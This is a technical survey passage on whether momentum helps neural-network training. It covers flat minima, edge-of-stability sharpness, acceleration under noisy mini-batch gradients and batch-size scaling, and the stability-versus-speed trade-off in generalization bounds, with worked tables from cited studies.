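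Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with full batches on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The best test accuracy was 95.72% across the learning rates they tried without momentum, and 96.22% across the values of β they tried with momentum at η = 0.1.

They also trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 640 and α fixed at 0.1. This is the comparison that the second view calls for, and test accuracy mostly rose with β:

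| β | η | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-16-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 85.1 ± 5.4 | 78.7 ± 9.3 | 80.0 ± 1.5 | 72.5 ± 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 81.5 ± 0.9 | 80.7 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 9.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 88.6 ± 0.7 | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 82.4 ± 0.7 | 75.4 ± 2.8 |

On CIFAR-100, β = 0.8 was best for three of the four networks, but the gain may come partly from reduced jitter around a solution. The learning rate stayed constant to the end, so the measured accuracy reflects this jitter as well as the quality of the solution. At equal α, momentum reduces the jitter where αλ is not small. The spreads across three runs and the last five passes of each were as large as 9.8 points at low β and 18.1 points for the WideResNet without momentum. Lowering the learning rate at the end would have shown how much of the gain remained.

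Ghosh and colleagues point out that momentum also reduces the variance of the updates, which works against its benefit because larger variance seems to help generalization. They think this is why SGD with momentum usually does only slightly better than SGD.

### Drift along the valley after the loss reaches zero

The gradient penalty fades as training approaches a minimum, because the gradient vanishes there. Even then, noise can keep pushing the parameters slowly along the valley of zero training loss towards flatter regions, as described in the previous section.

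Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, faster*, studied this drift for SGD with label noise, a technique that adds a small random error to the training labels at every step. Label noise makes the parameters drift towards places where the curvatures, summed over all directions, are smaller. The drift takes on the order of

(1 − β)²/(ε²η²) steps,

where ε is the size of the noise. Raising β speeds it up. But momentum also needs about 1/(1 − β) steps to settle after a disturbance, and that time grows with β. Training along the valley is fastest when the two times are equal, which happens when 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3).

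When η falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the drift takes 100 times as many steps if β is fixed, but about 4.6 times as many if β follows the rule.

Cowsik and colleagues tested the rule on a ResNet-18 already trained with full batches to perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10. They continued training with label noise for a fixed number of passes at many values of η and β, moved the parameters back to the valley floor, and recorded test accuracy. The best 1 − β was about 0.11 × η^0.660, with an exponent very close to the predicted 2/3. At η = 1 this gives β = 0.89, near the usual 0.9.

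This supports the claim that momentum can reach a better model sooner, at least when η is fixed. However, the drift time, 1/(ε²α²), depends on η and β only through the effective learning rate α, so plain SGD at the same α would drift equally fast. This agrees with the previous section's theorem about drift at small α. Momentum has an advantage only if SGD can't use that α. With η = 0.1, the rule gives β ≈ 0.976 and α ≈ 4.2, at which SGD would diverge in any direction with curvature above about 0.5.

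### Where the sharpness settles

In many experiments with a constant learning rate, a neural network's sharpness rises during training until it reaches the largest value at which training is stable, then stays close to that value. The flatness of the final solution therefore depends partly on the optimizer's stability limit, not only on the data.

Andreyev and colleagues studied how momentum affects this process. They trained small networks, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with a squared-error loss, and tracked a quantity they call Batch Sharpness. This is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. It measures the curvature that a typical update encounters.

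Batch Sharpness rose early in training and then levelled off. With small batches, which here means 16 images or fewer, the plateau was near 2(1 − β)/η for both heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum. With large batches, it was near the ordinary stability limit for exact gradients. In between was a broad transition, where much ordinary CIFAR-10 training takes place. For η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, the formulas give these plateaus:

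| Method | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.005 | 400 | 400 |
| Heavy-ball, η = 0.005 | 40 | 760 |
| Nesterov, η = 0.005 | 40 | 271 |
| SGD, η = 0.05 | 40 | 40 |

At the same η, heavy-ball momentum thus settles at a tenth of SGD's sharpness with small batches and at nearly twice SGD's sharpness with large batches. The sharpness of the whole training loss also levelled off, at a lower value when batches were small. In a run with 16 images per batch, η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, it ended at 12.8, compared with a predicted Batch Sharpness of 20.

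A plateau doesn't prove that stability stops the rise, so Andreyev and colleagues changed the settings during training. In one run with batches of 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, the predicted plateau was 50. After 75,000 steps, they raised β to 0.95, which lowered the predicted plateau to 25. The training loss spiked, and Batch Sharpness then settled at the new level. Raising η to 0.0067 or reducing the batch size had the same effect.

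When they instead lowered β to 0.875 after 150,000 steps, which raises the plateau to 62.5, the loss did not spike and Batch Sharpness slowly climbed. Changing the batch size doesn't change the loss surface of the whole training set, yet it could set off a spike or a new climb. So the limit must depend on the curvatures of the batches, which the sharpness of the full loss doesn't capture.

These tests are good evidence that small-batch momentum trains at a limit of stability. But the networks were small, no larger than a ResNet-18, and Andreyev and colleagues have not proved that Batch Sharpness itself governs stability under momentum.

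### Flatter than which SGD?

The main objection comes from the last row of the table, where SGD at η = 0.05 has the same effective learning rate as momentum at η = 0.005 and the same small-batch plateau. This agrees with the matched runs in the previous section. Small-batch momentum leads to flatter solutions than SGD at the same η, but so does raising SGD's learning rate.

With large batches, the comparison at equal α is worse for the flatness argument, since momentum's stability limit is 19 times as high as SGD's. This seems to contradict Ghosh and colleagues, whose penalty is 19 times stronger under momentum and should lead to flatter solutions. But their formula is a small-step approximation that holds only while 9.5αλ is well below 1, and αλ is 38 at the stability limit for heavy-ball momentum. The penalty therefore describes momentum far from the limit, but training often ends up at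 the limit, where momentum is stable at much sharper solutions than SGD.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the theory of training at the stability limit predicts that momentum hurts generalization. They cite their MNIST result, where momentum did better, as evidence against it. Jelassi and Li also found their largest gains with full batches, where the stability limits allow momentum to settle in sharper places than gradient descent at the same η. If their networks trained near those limits, flatness is unlikely to explain the gains.

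### When momentum selects the same solution

In some models, momentum provably doesn't affect which solution training reaches. The simplest is linear regression with more parameters than examples, where many solutions fit the data perfectly. Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 5, and training starts at (0, 0). Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). Momentum only adds a weighted sum of past gradients, which is also a multiple of (1, 2). The parameters therefore stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the only point on that line that fits the example is (1, 2). Any β that lets training converge leads to this solution.

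*Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks* (Papazov, Pesme and Flammarion, 2024) gives the general version of this result, which goes back to Alvarez (2000). Momentum that starts from rest converges to the solution closest to the starting point, as gradient descent does.

Something similar holds for linear classifiers when a straight boundary can separate the classes. *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent and SGD converge to the same boundary with or without momentum, for any β below 1 and a constant learning rate. This boundary has the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. But the result describes only the limit of very long training. The parameters grow like the logarithm of the number of steps while their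 deviation from the largest-margin direction stays bounded, so the boundary converges very slowly. After a million steps, the logarithm is only about 14, and two runs could still have noticeably different boundaries.

Momentum can change the solution if the model is not linear in its parameters. Papazov and colleagues studied a diagonal linear network, in which each coefficient of a linear regression is a product uv of two weights. Under plain gradient descent, a step with gradient g multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²g². A smaller final imbalance leads to a solution with fewer large coefficients, which is better if only a few inputs matter. Their formulas imply that, at equal α, momentum makes the imbalance shrink (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same factor as in the gradient penalty (19 at β = 0.9). This holds as long as the weights change slowly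 and u + v and u − v don't change sign.

In their experiments, the model had 30 inputs, five of which mattered, and was trained on 20 examples. The test loss depended on η and β only through η/(1 − β)². As this number increased, the test loss fell below that of gradient descent and then rose, so momentum helped only up to a point. The best value of this number depended on the data. The effect was clear only when the inputs did not average to zero.

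The proof covers a much narrower range of settings than the experiments. In this setup, the proof requires η/(1 − β)² to be below roughly 0.00002, which means η below 0.0000002 at β = 0.9. Papazov and colleagues say that their condition is loose and that the best setting does not satisfy it.

### Does a flat minimum generalize better?

Even if momentum reliably found flatter minima, that would matter only if flatness improved test error. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can change a neural network's sharpness without changing what it computes. In the two-parameter model above, with x = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions, but the curvature is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

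This kind of rescaling can't make a solution arbitrarily flat, because the sharpness is lowest when the two layers have equal weights. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) gives a stronger counterexample by constructing, for a small network with one input and the logistic loss, arbitrarily flat solutions that fit any labels, including meaningless ones. In its experiments, gradient descent did not converge to such solutions, particularly with many examples, and the paper proves that flatness can still imply generalization within certain regions of the data.

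Sharp solutions can also generalize well. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained classifiers on synthetic problems and found that a tighter boundary between the classes can increase sharpness even when the classifier generalizes perfectly. They conclude that sharpness depends on the function being learned, and that flatness does not always indicate good generalization.

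Other researchers have tried to fix the measure of flatness. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, replace the largest curvature with a "soft rank", which roughly counts the directions with substantial curvature. They show that it captures the expected generalization gap for large samples when the network's confidence matches its accuracy and some further conditions hold. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines a measure of flatness that doesn't change when the weights are rescaled, and uses it to bound the generalization gap. The constant in the bound grows with the square of the dimension, so for a large network the bound may be too loose to be informative.

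Andreyev and colleagues measured ordinary curvatures instead of these repaired versions and leave the effect on model performance to future work. A drop in sharpness from 400 to 40 may therefore come with a better, worse or equally good model. Jelassi and Li's test accuracies are more direct evidence that momentum can help, and that evidence is strongest for full-batch training without batch normalization or data augmentation.

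## Does momentum save steps when gradients come from small batches?

Momentum helped Jelassi and Li's networks most when every step used the whole training set. Its effect on speed also depends on the batch size. With exact gradients, momentum can cut the number of steps from the order of κ to the order of √κ. But the 2016 conjecture is about SGD, whose small batches give noisy gradients.

### The noise term in the best possible rate

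Lan (2011), in *An optimal method for stochastic composite optimization*, adapted Nesterov's method to noisy gradients and proved that it then attains the best rate any method can guarantee on convex losses. Ji and Lan (2026), in *Stochastic Auto-conditioned Fast Gradient Methods with Optimal Rates*, give this rate as the number of gradients needed to bring the expected error down to ε. Up to constant factors, it is

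√(LD²/ε) + σ²D²/ε²,

where L is the largest curvature, D is the diameter of the region that contains the parameters, and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. For plain SGD the first term is LD²/ε, and the noise term is the same.

The table gives the number of steps for LD² = 1 and σ²D² = 0.0001, using one gradient per step and ignoring constants.

| Target error ε | SGD | Accelerated | Speed-up | Speed-up without noise |
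|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 11 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,100 | 132 | 8.4 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 10,100 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,300 | 1.1 | 316 |

Acceleration saves more steps as the target error ε gets smaller, provided the gradients are exact. If they are noisy, the gain peaks and then disappears, because the noise term in the step count grows as 1/ε² and soon exceeds the other terms.

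Averaging a batch of B gradients divides σ² by B. For a target of 0.0001, a batch of 100 cuts the accelerated method's steps from 10,100 to 200, but SGD's only from 20,000 to 10,100. Half of SGD's 20,000 steps don't depend on noise, so a larger batch can at most halve the total. However, the accelerated method processes 20,000 examples at a batch size of 100, about twice the 10,100 it processes at a batch size of 1.

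Ji and Lan's method keeps the accelerated step count by increasing the batch size during the run. If the curvature and noise stay the same, the batch grows with the square of the step number. Halving the error then takes about 1.4 times as many steps but four times as many examples. This fits the earlier finding that gradient errors do the most damage late in an accelerated run.

### Noise that fades near the minimum

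Lan's bound assumes that the variance of the noise never exceeds a fixed σ². Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent For Least Squares Regression*, point out that this assumption fails for least-squares regression, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared errors. Suppose an example has inputs a and the label a·x⋆ + e, where x⋆ is the best possible parameter vector and e is the part of the label that the model can't predict. The error in that example's gradient at x is

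(aaᵀ − H)(x − x⋆) − e·a,

where H is the average of aaᵀ over all examples. The part that contains x − x⋆ is multiplicative noise, which shrinks as the model approaches the minimum. The part that contains e is additive noise, which stays.

In a one-parameter model where a² is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average curvature is 1. At a distance of 1 from the minimum, the true gradient is 1 and a single example gives 0 or 2. At a distance of 0.01, the true gradient is 0.01 and a single example gives 0 or 0.02. The relative error is the same at both distances, but the absolute error is a hundred times smaller at 0.01.

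If a model can fit every training example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum and there is no additive noise. *Nesterov acceleration in benignly non-convex landscapes* (2024) describes purely multiplicative noise as much more realistic for networks with more parameters than they need to fit their data. Such noise is milder because SGD can converge to the minimum with a constant learning rate.

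Multiplicative noise is harsher in another respect. On a quadratic, additive noise adds a steady error but doesn't change how fast the starting error shrinks, so an accelerated method keeps its speed until its error falls to that steady level. Multiplicative noise grows with the error, and the noisier gradients then make the error larger. This can slow an accelerated method from the first step or make it diverge.

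Liu and Belkin (2018), in *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning*, studied this kind of noise and found that the usual stochastic momentum methods don't accelerate, even on quadratics with a single minimum. Gupta, Siegel and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Nesterov acceleration despite very noisy gradients*, proved that Nesterov's method keeps its 1/T² rate on convex losses if σ, now the size of the noise relative to the true gradient, is below 1. They believe that this condition can't be relaxed.

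A single example rarely meets the condition. Suppose a model has two independent, normally distributed inputs with curvatures 1 and 0.0001, and is off by 1 in the flat direction only. The true gradient is then 0.0001, but a single example's gradient also has a component in the steep direction, with a typical size of √(1 × 0.0001) = 0.01. The noise is about 100 times as large as the true gradient, so a batch would need about 10,000 examples to bring σ below 1.

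### A problem on which heavy-ball momentum can't beat SGD

As of 2018, no one had proved that ordinary momentum gives any speed-up over SGD with small batches. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2018), in *On the insufficiency of existing momentum schemes for Stochastic Optimization*, proved that on some simple problems the speed-up is at most a constant factor.

The problem is a least-squares regression with two parameters, and the model can fit the data exactly. Each example involves only one of the parameters, chosen with equal probability. One parameter has a high average curvature, λ₁, and the other has a low one, λ₂. A constant c, at least 2, measures how much the curvature varies between examples. The condition number that governs SGD on this problem is κ = cλ₁/λ₂.

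Kidambi and colleagues show that for every choice of η and β, either the error in the steep direction doesn't shrink, or the squared error in the flat direction is multiplied by at least about 1 − 500/κ at each step. Heavy-ball momentum therefore needs at least on the order of κ steps, as SGD does. The constant 500 is loose, and they believe 5 or less would also work.

The stability condition in their proof explains the result. In terms of the effective learning rate α, the steep direction is stable only if

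αλ₁ < 2(1 + β)/(c + (c − 2)β).

With c = 2, the limit on αλ₁ is 1 + β, which is 1 without momentum and at most 2 with it. At β = 0.9 the limit is 1.9, whereas exact gradients would allow 38. Progress in the flat direction depends mainly on α. For a given α, tuning β can at best about double the speed in that direction, and since α can't rise much above SGD's limit, the number of steps stays of order κ.

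For curvatures of 1 and 0.0001 and c = 2, κ is 20,000. SGD is then guaranteed to reduce the error by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20,000 steps, and momentum can improve on this only by a constant factor.

Kidambi and colleagues also tested whether the problem is a special case. They ran two-parameter regressions, on inputs like those in the proof and on normally distributed inputs, at nine condition numbers κ from 16 to 4,096. For both kinds of momentum, they tried 100 combinations of η and β and kept the best. They fitted the number of steps needed to a power of κ. The power was between 0.85 and 0.98 for SGD, heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum, while full acceleration would give about 0.5. So the result seems to hold more widely, including for Nesterov momentum, which the proof doesn't cover.

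### Methods built for noisy gradients

The lower bound applies to heavy-ball momentum, and other methods can do better. The year before, Jain and colleagues designed an accelerated version of SGD for least squares. After each ordinary short step, it pulls the parameters towards a second point, which is a running average of long gradient steps. The short steps are stable in steep directions, while the long steps make progress in flat ones.

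In the simplified version that Kidambi and colleagues describe, if the setting for the condition number is 10,000, the long step is about 14,000 times as long as the short one. But the running average gives each long step a weight of at most 0.0049, so one gradient moves the average by at most 70 short steps. Another setting lowers this limit when the gradients are noisier. With exact gradients, the method is the same as Nesterov's.

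After n examples, each used once, the excess risk of Jain and colleagues' method is at most of order

e^(−n/(20√(κκ̃))) × (starting excess risk) + 11σ²d/n,

where d is the number of parameters and σ² is now the variance of the label noise. For SGD with averaging, the corresponding bound is e^(−n/κ) times the starting excess risk plus 2σ²d/n. The new quantity κ̃, the statistical condition number, is roughly the number of examples needed to reveal the curvature in every direction. It is never larger than κ.

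The error due to the starting point shrinks faster with this method than with SGD, and the noise term is larger only by a constant factor. Because every example is new, these bounds apply to error on unseen data. So in this setting, a faster method can match SGD's guarantee on new data up to constants, which is evidence against a general trade-off between speed and generalization.

In the problem above, with κ = 20,000 and κ̃ = 2, the error falls by a factor of e every 4,000 steps under this guarantee, compared with every 20,000 steps for SGD. The factor of 20 in the guarantee is probably an artifact of the proof, and without it the 4,000 steps would be 200.

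No method can speed up training on every problem. Jain and colleagues give an example in which each input vector has a single non-zero entry, and some entries are non-zero much less often than others. If the rarest is non-zero once in 100,000 examples, κ is 100,000. After 10,000 examples there is a 90% chance that it has always been zero, and no algorithm can learn its coefficient until it is non-zero. Here κ̃ equals κ, and the accelerated method is no faster than SGD. With 50 normally distributed inputs and the same κ, κ̃ is only about 50, so √(κκ̃) is about 2,200, far below κ, and the accelerated method can be much faster.

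Liu and Belkin's MaSS is a similar remedy that adds a correction to Nesterov's update. They prove that it improves on SGD, and on normally distributed data it matches the accelerated rate for exact gradients. Gupta and colleagues' AGNES also modifies Nesterov's method, adding one more learning rate, which restores acceleration however large the multiplicative noise is. Heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum have only η and β, so the settings that speed up flat directions also determine how much noise the steep ones can tolerate. The methods designed for noisy gradients have an extra setting that allows separate control of these two effects.

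### Tests on networks with batches of 1, 8 and 128

Kidambi and colleagues then compared the methods on neural networks. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST with a setup similar to that of Sutskever and colleagues, but used batches of one and eight instead of 200. They chose the best settings for each method by training error and averaged ten runs. With batches of eight, heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum lowered the loss faster than SGD. With batches of one, all three were about equally fast, and the accelerated SGD of Jain and colleagues was faster.

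They also trained a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, for 120 passes through the data with batches of 128 and for 40 passes with batches of 8. The table gives the final test errors, with settings tuned separately for each method.

| Method | Batch of 128 | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.32 ± 0.21% | 9.57 ± 0.18% |
| Heavy-ball | 7.98 ± 0.19% | 9.28 ± 0.25% |
| Nesterov | 7.63 ± 0.18% | 9.07 ± 0.18% |
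| Accelerated SGD | 7.23 ± 0.22% | 8.52 ± 0.16% |

Nesterov momentum trained faster than SGD with batches of 128 but not with batches of eight. The final test errors of SGD, Nesterov momentum and heavy-ball momentum were close at both batch sizes, and slightly lower with momentum. Errors can't be compared between batch sizes because the small-batch runs were shorter.

The accelerated method was the fastest and had the lowest test error, which is the opposite of what we would expect if momentum sped up training at the cost of generalization. But the method also had one more setting to tune, so it had more chances to do well in the search.

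Kidambi and colleagues concluded from these results that momentum helps in practice only because people use batches large enough to make the gradients nearly exact. The evidence on training speed supports this, but the CIFAR-10 test errors suggest that "only" is slightly too strong, since momentum kept a small lead even with batches of eight.

### A speed-up in proportion to the batch size

If momentum doesn't help with one example per batch but accelerates fully with exact gradients, it must start to help at some batch size in between. Earlier theorems put that batch size very high. One by Bollapragada, Chen and Ward requires batches of order κ√κ, or about a million examples for κ = 10,000.

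Garg and Dereziński (2026), in *Perfect Parallelization in Mini-Batch SGD with Classical Momentum Acceleration*, proved that the benefit starts much sooner. They studied quadratic losses on which the model can fit every example exactly, so all the noise is multiplicative. With batches of B examples and a suitable β, heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum need on the order of

κ/B + √κ

steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their κ compares the largest curvature of any single example with the smallest average curvature. Without momentum, their bound is of order κ at every batch size. For κ = 10,000, ignoring constants and the logarithm, momentum gives the following figures.

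| Batch size | β = 1 − 1/B, up to 0.99 | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 110 | 110,000 |

Until the batch size reaches about √κ, which is 100 here, using ten times as many examples per step cuts the number of steps nearly tenfold. The total work barely changes, so a machine that can process the examples in parallel finishes almost ten times sooner. Beyond that batch size, momentum is already close to its speed with exact gradients, so larger batches mostly waste examples.

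The best β depends on the batch size for the same reason that heavy-ball momentum fails with single examples. Consider one direction whose curvature is 1 on average and has a variance of 1 between examples. Averaging B examples reduces the variance to 1/B, and the formula of Andreyev and colleagues for the largest stable α becomes

1/α = (1 − β)/(2(1 + β)) + 1/(2B).

The noise term, 1/(2B), shrinks as the batch grows. With a batch of one, α can't exceed 2 whatever β is. With ten examples, β = 0.9 allows α up to 13, and no β allows more than 20. With 100 examples and β = 0.99, α can reach 133. Plain SGD's limits at these batch sizes are 1, 1.8 and 2.0. The largest α that momentum allows therefore grows roughly in proportion to the batch size, while SGD's limit levels off near 2. Raising β much beyond 1 − 1/B gains little, because the noise term then sets the limit.

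In a poster on their study, Kidambi and colleagues quote a similar observation by Smith and colleagues (2018), who used batches of roughly 8,000 to 19,000 and found that larger batches allow more momentum.

Garg and Dereziński's bounds may somewhat overstate momentum's advantage over plain SGD. In their analysis, the learning rate without momentum never exceeds one over the largest curvature of any single example. If the average curvature is much lower than this largest curvature, larger batches let plain SGD use higher learning rates too.

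They tested the theory on four public datasets using kernel ridge regression, a classical method that requires solving a large system of linear equations. Their base algorithm solved for a block of unknowns at a time, and they averaged B such updates per step. Without momentum, averaging up to 32 updates did not reduce the number of steps. With Nesterov momentum and β = 1 − 1/B, total work stayed constant as B grew, up to a saturation point. A specialized accelerated method tended to be better at B = 1, but ordinary momentum made better use of large batches.

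These problems have no additive noise. For problems that do, Garg and Dereziński cite a bound of order √κ + d/(Bε) steps for heavy-ball momentum, which holds under different assumptions and with a carefully designed learning-rate schedule. With κ = 10,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is of order 100 + 10,000/B. Larger batches again help until B is about 100, but when B = 1 the noise term accounts for 99% of the steps.

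### Steps to a target error in neural networks

Neural networks are not quadratic, so we need measurements to know whether they follow the same pattern. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) report the largest set in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, for which they trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm. For each batch size, they recorded how many steps it took to reach a chosen error on data not used for training. They retuned the learning rate, its schedule and the momentum coefficient at every batch size, so no method ran with settings chosen for another.

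The curve had the same general shape in every case. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps. The savings then shrank until larger batches saved nothing. The batch size at which the savings ended varied widely between networks and datasets.

Shallue and colleagues compared plain SGD with heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum on small image classifiers, including a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10. At small batch sizes, all three needed about the same number of steps. As the batch size grew, the number of steps with momentum kept falling proportionally well after SGD's had levelled off, so momentum needed far fewer steps at large batch sizes.

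The target was an error on unseen data, so momentum did not reach it sooner by fitting the training set at the expense of new examples. The comparison does not show which method would reach the lowest error with unlimited time. Shallue and colleagues also found no evidence that larger batches worsen out-of-sample error, and they attributed most of the disagreement in earlier work to differences in tuning and in the amount of computation allowed. Momentum saves steps when batches are large, so if large batches did harm generalization, the speed-up would come with that harm.

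*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) reproduces these patterns with a simple model that has a quadratic loss and additive gradient noise. The noise variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction and inversely proportional to the batch size B.

A similar calculation shows why the curves separate. Far from the stability limit, the steady error is proportional to α/B, so for a given target error the largest usable α grows in proportion to B. Suppose noise limits α to 0.01 at a batch size of 1, the largest curvature is 1 and the smallest is 0.0001. To stay well clear of instability, we cap α at 1 for SGD and 19 for momentum with β = 0.9, half their limits for exact gradients. The table gives the steps needed to halve the error in the flattest direction.

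| Batch size | α that noise allows | SGD | Heavy-ball, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 693,000 | 693,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 69,300 | 69,300 |
| 100 | 1 | 6,930 | 6,930 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,930 | 690 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6,930 | 360 |

Up to a batch size of 100, noise limits SGD equally with and without momentum, and momentum saves no steps. At larger batch sizes, curvature limits plain SGD, while SGD with momentum can use a larger α, up to its own higher limit.

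In experiments on neural networks, Zhang and colleagues found that Adam and K-FAC benefited from much larger batches than SGD with momentum did. K-FAC rescales gradients using estimates of the curvature. Like momentum, this rescaling helps with uneven curvature, and it helps most when gradient noise no longer limits progress.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD*, compared runs with and without momentum at the same batch size and effective learning rate. When that rate was low, both trained at almost the same speed. Above a threshold, momentum was faster, and its lead grew with the batch size.

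They also tracked the curvature of the loss along the direction of each update. The two runs began to differ when this curvature suddenly jumped in the SGD run, which then slowed down. Momentum prevented or delayed the jump. This agrees with the earlier evidence that momentum's advantage at equal α comes from stability in steep directions, not from averaging away noise.

Above the threshold, however, matching α puts SGD at a disadvantage, as it did in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. Shallue and colleagues' retuned comparisons are therefore a better guide to how many steps momentum saves.

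## Does stopping earlier repay the lost stability?

With exact gradients, Nesterov momentum needs fewer steps but loses stability faster. On quadratic losses, the two effects nearly cancel if training stops at the right time.

### Two bounds that cancel

Chen and colleagues compared the two effects for convex quadratic losses when every step uses all n examples. In the bounds below, G is the largest gradient norm any example can produce, D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and the step size η is at most 1/L.

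| Method | Uniform stability after T steps | Optimization error after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2ηG²T/n | 2D²/(ηT) |
| Nesterov | 4ηG²T²/n | 2D²/(ηT²) |

The sum of a method's two bounds limits its excess risk.

The T² in Nesterov's stability bound comes from the method's schedule, which raises β towards 1 as roughly 1 − 3/t at step t. Suppose swapping one training example adds a constant push p to every step. Under gradient descent, the runs with and without the swap are then pT apart after T steps. Under Nesterov's schedule, each step also repeats nearly all of the previous one, so the gap grows by about pt/4 at step t and reaches about pT²/8 after T steps. The gradients that lower the training error build up in the same way, which is why the method is fast.

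For n = 1,000,000, ignoring all constants, the sums are T/n + 1/T for gradient descent and T²/n + 1/T² for Nesterov's method:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 100 |

The sum of optimization error and instability is lowest near 1,000 steps for gradient descent and near 32 for Nesterov's method. At those points, both methods have an optimization error of 0.001 and an instability of 0.001, for a total of 0.002. Replacing T with T² in gradient descent's sum gives the sum for Nesterov's method, so Nesterov's method after T steps is where gradient descent would be after T² steps. Nesterov's method is therefore less stable than gradient descent after the same number of steps, but not at the same training error.

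With the constants from the first table, the best totals are 4GD/√n for gradient descent and 5.7GD/√n for Nesterov's method. This factor of 1.4 may come from the proofs rather than the methods.

Heavy-ball momentum with a constant β does not make up for its weaker stability bound with a faster convergence rate on general convex losses. Its optimization error on those losses falls as 1/T, the same rate as gradient descent. Its stability bound on quadratics is 4ηG²T/((1 − √β)n), which grows in proportion to T. At β = 0.9 and the same effective learning rate, this bound is 3.9 times that of gradient descent.

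Chen and colleagues checked the growth rates with logistic regression on 500 examples from a breast cancer dataset. They changed one example and measured how far apart the two runs moved, averaging over 50 repeats. The distance grew in proportion to T for gradient descent, SGD and heavy-ball momentum, and in proportion to T² for Nesterov's method. The logistic loss isn't quadratic, so the T² pattern held beyond the case they had proved.

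They also ran a simulated classification problem with 2,000 examples. With 20 inputs, the test error followed the optimization error. With 200 inputs, Nesterov's method began to overfit, and the sum of its measured instability and optimization error tracked the test error well. They suggest stopping when instability and optimization error are about equal.

### Why a faster method must be less stable

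Chen and colleagues proved that no method can be both as fast as Nesterov's and as stable as gradient descent on all smooth convex losses. Such a method would have a lower worst-case error on new data than any method can achieve with the same number of training examples.

No method can have both an instability of T/n and an optimization error of 1/T² after T steps on n examples. With a million examples, the sum of the two would be lowest after 126 steps, at 0.00019. But no method can guarantee an excess risk below the order of 1/√n, which is 0.001 here. The sum would be 5 times smaller than this limit with a million examples and 53 times smaller with a trillion. This ratio keeps growing with n, so no choice of constants can remove the contradiction.

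The limit comes from an argument about coin flips. Suppose each training example is a flip of a coin that lands heads either 50.02% or 49.98% of the time, and the best model depends on which coin it is. In a million flips, the expected numbers of heads differ by about 400, but chance alone typically shifts the count by about 500. Any rule for telling the coins apart is therefore wrong at least a quarter of the time for at least one of them. Chen and colleagues choose a loss function for which a wrong guess adds on the order of 1/√n to the loss, where n is the number of training examples.

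The same reasoning applies to any convergence rate. If a method's instability is at most s(T)/n and its optimization error doesn't depend on n, the optimization error can't fall faster than 1/s(T). An optimization error of 1/T² therefore requires instability to grow at least as fast as T²/n.

This worst-case result adds the worst instability over all losses and data distributions to the worst optimization error, which may occur on a different problem. It doesn't show that the faster method is less stable on any particular dataset. It also doesn't show that the lost stability makes the final model worse, since the lowest sum of the two terms for Nesterov's method on quadratics is already of order 1/√n, the limit for every method.

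### Why test error falls and then rises

Least squares shows what happens inside the bounds. Take a direction in which the training loss has curvature λ and the best possible coefficient is a. Noise in the labels, with variance σ², shifts the training minimum away from a by a random amount with variance σ²/(nλ). The shift is largest in flat directions, where the inputs vary little and reveal little. If training starts at zero and has covered a fraction f of the distance to the training minimum, the direction adds

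λa²(1 − f)² + σ²f²/n

to the expected squared prediction error on new data with the same curvatures. The first term is signal that the model hasn't learned yet, and the second is noise that it has.

Gradient descent has f = 1 − (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps. It has nearly converged along directions where ηλ is well above 1/T and made little progress along those where it is well below. For Nesterov's method, the boundary is near 1/T². Both methods make progress along directions with larger λ first, but Nesterov's method reaches the weaker directions sooner. After 100 steps, gradient descent has reached directions with ηλ of about 0.01, while Nesterov's method has reached those with ηλ of about 0.0001.

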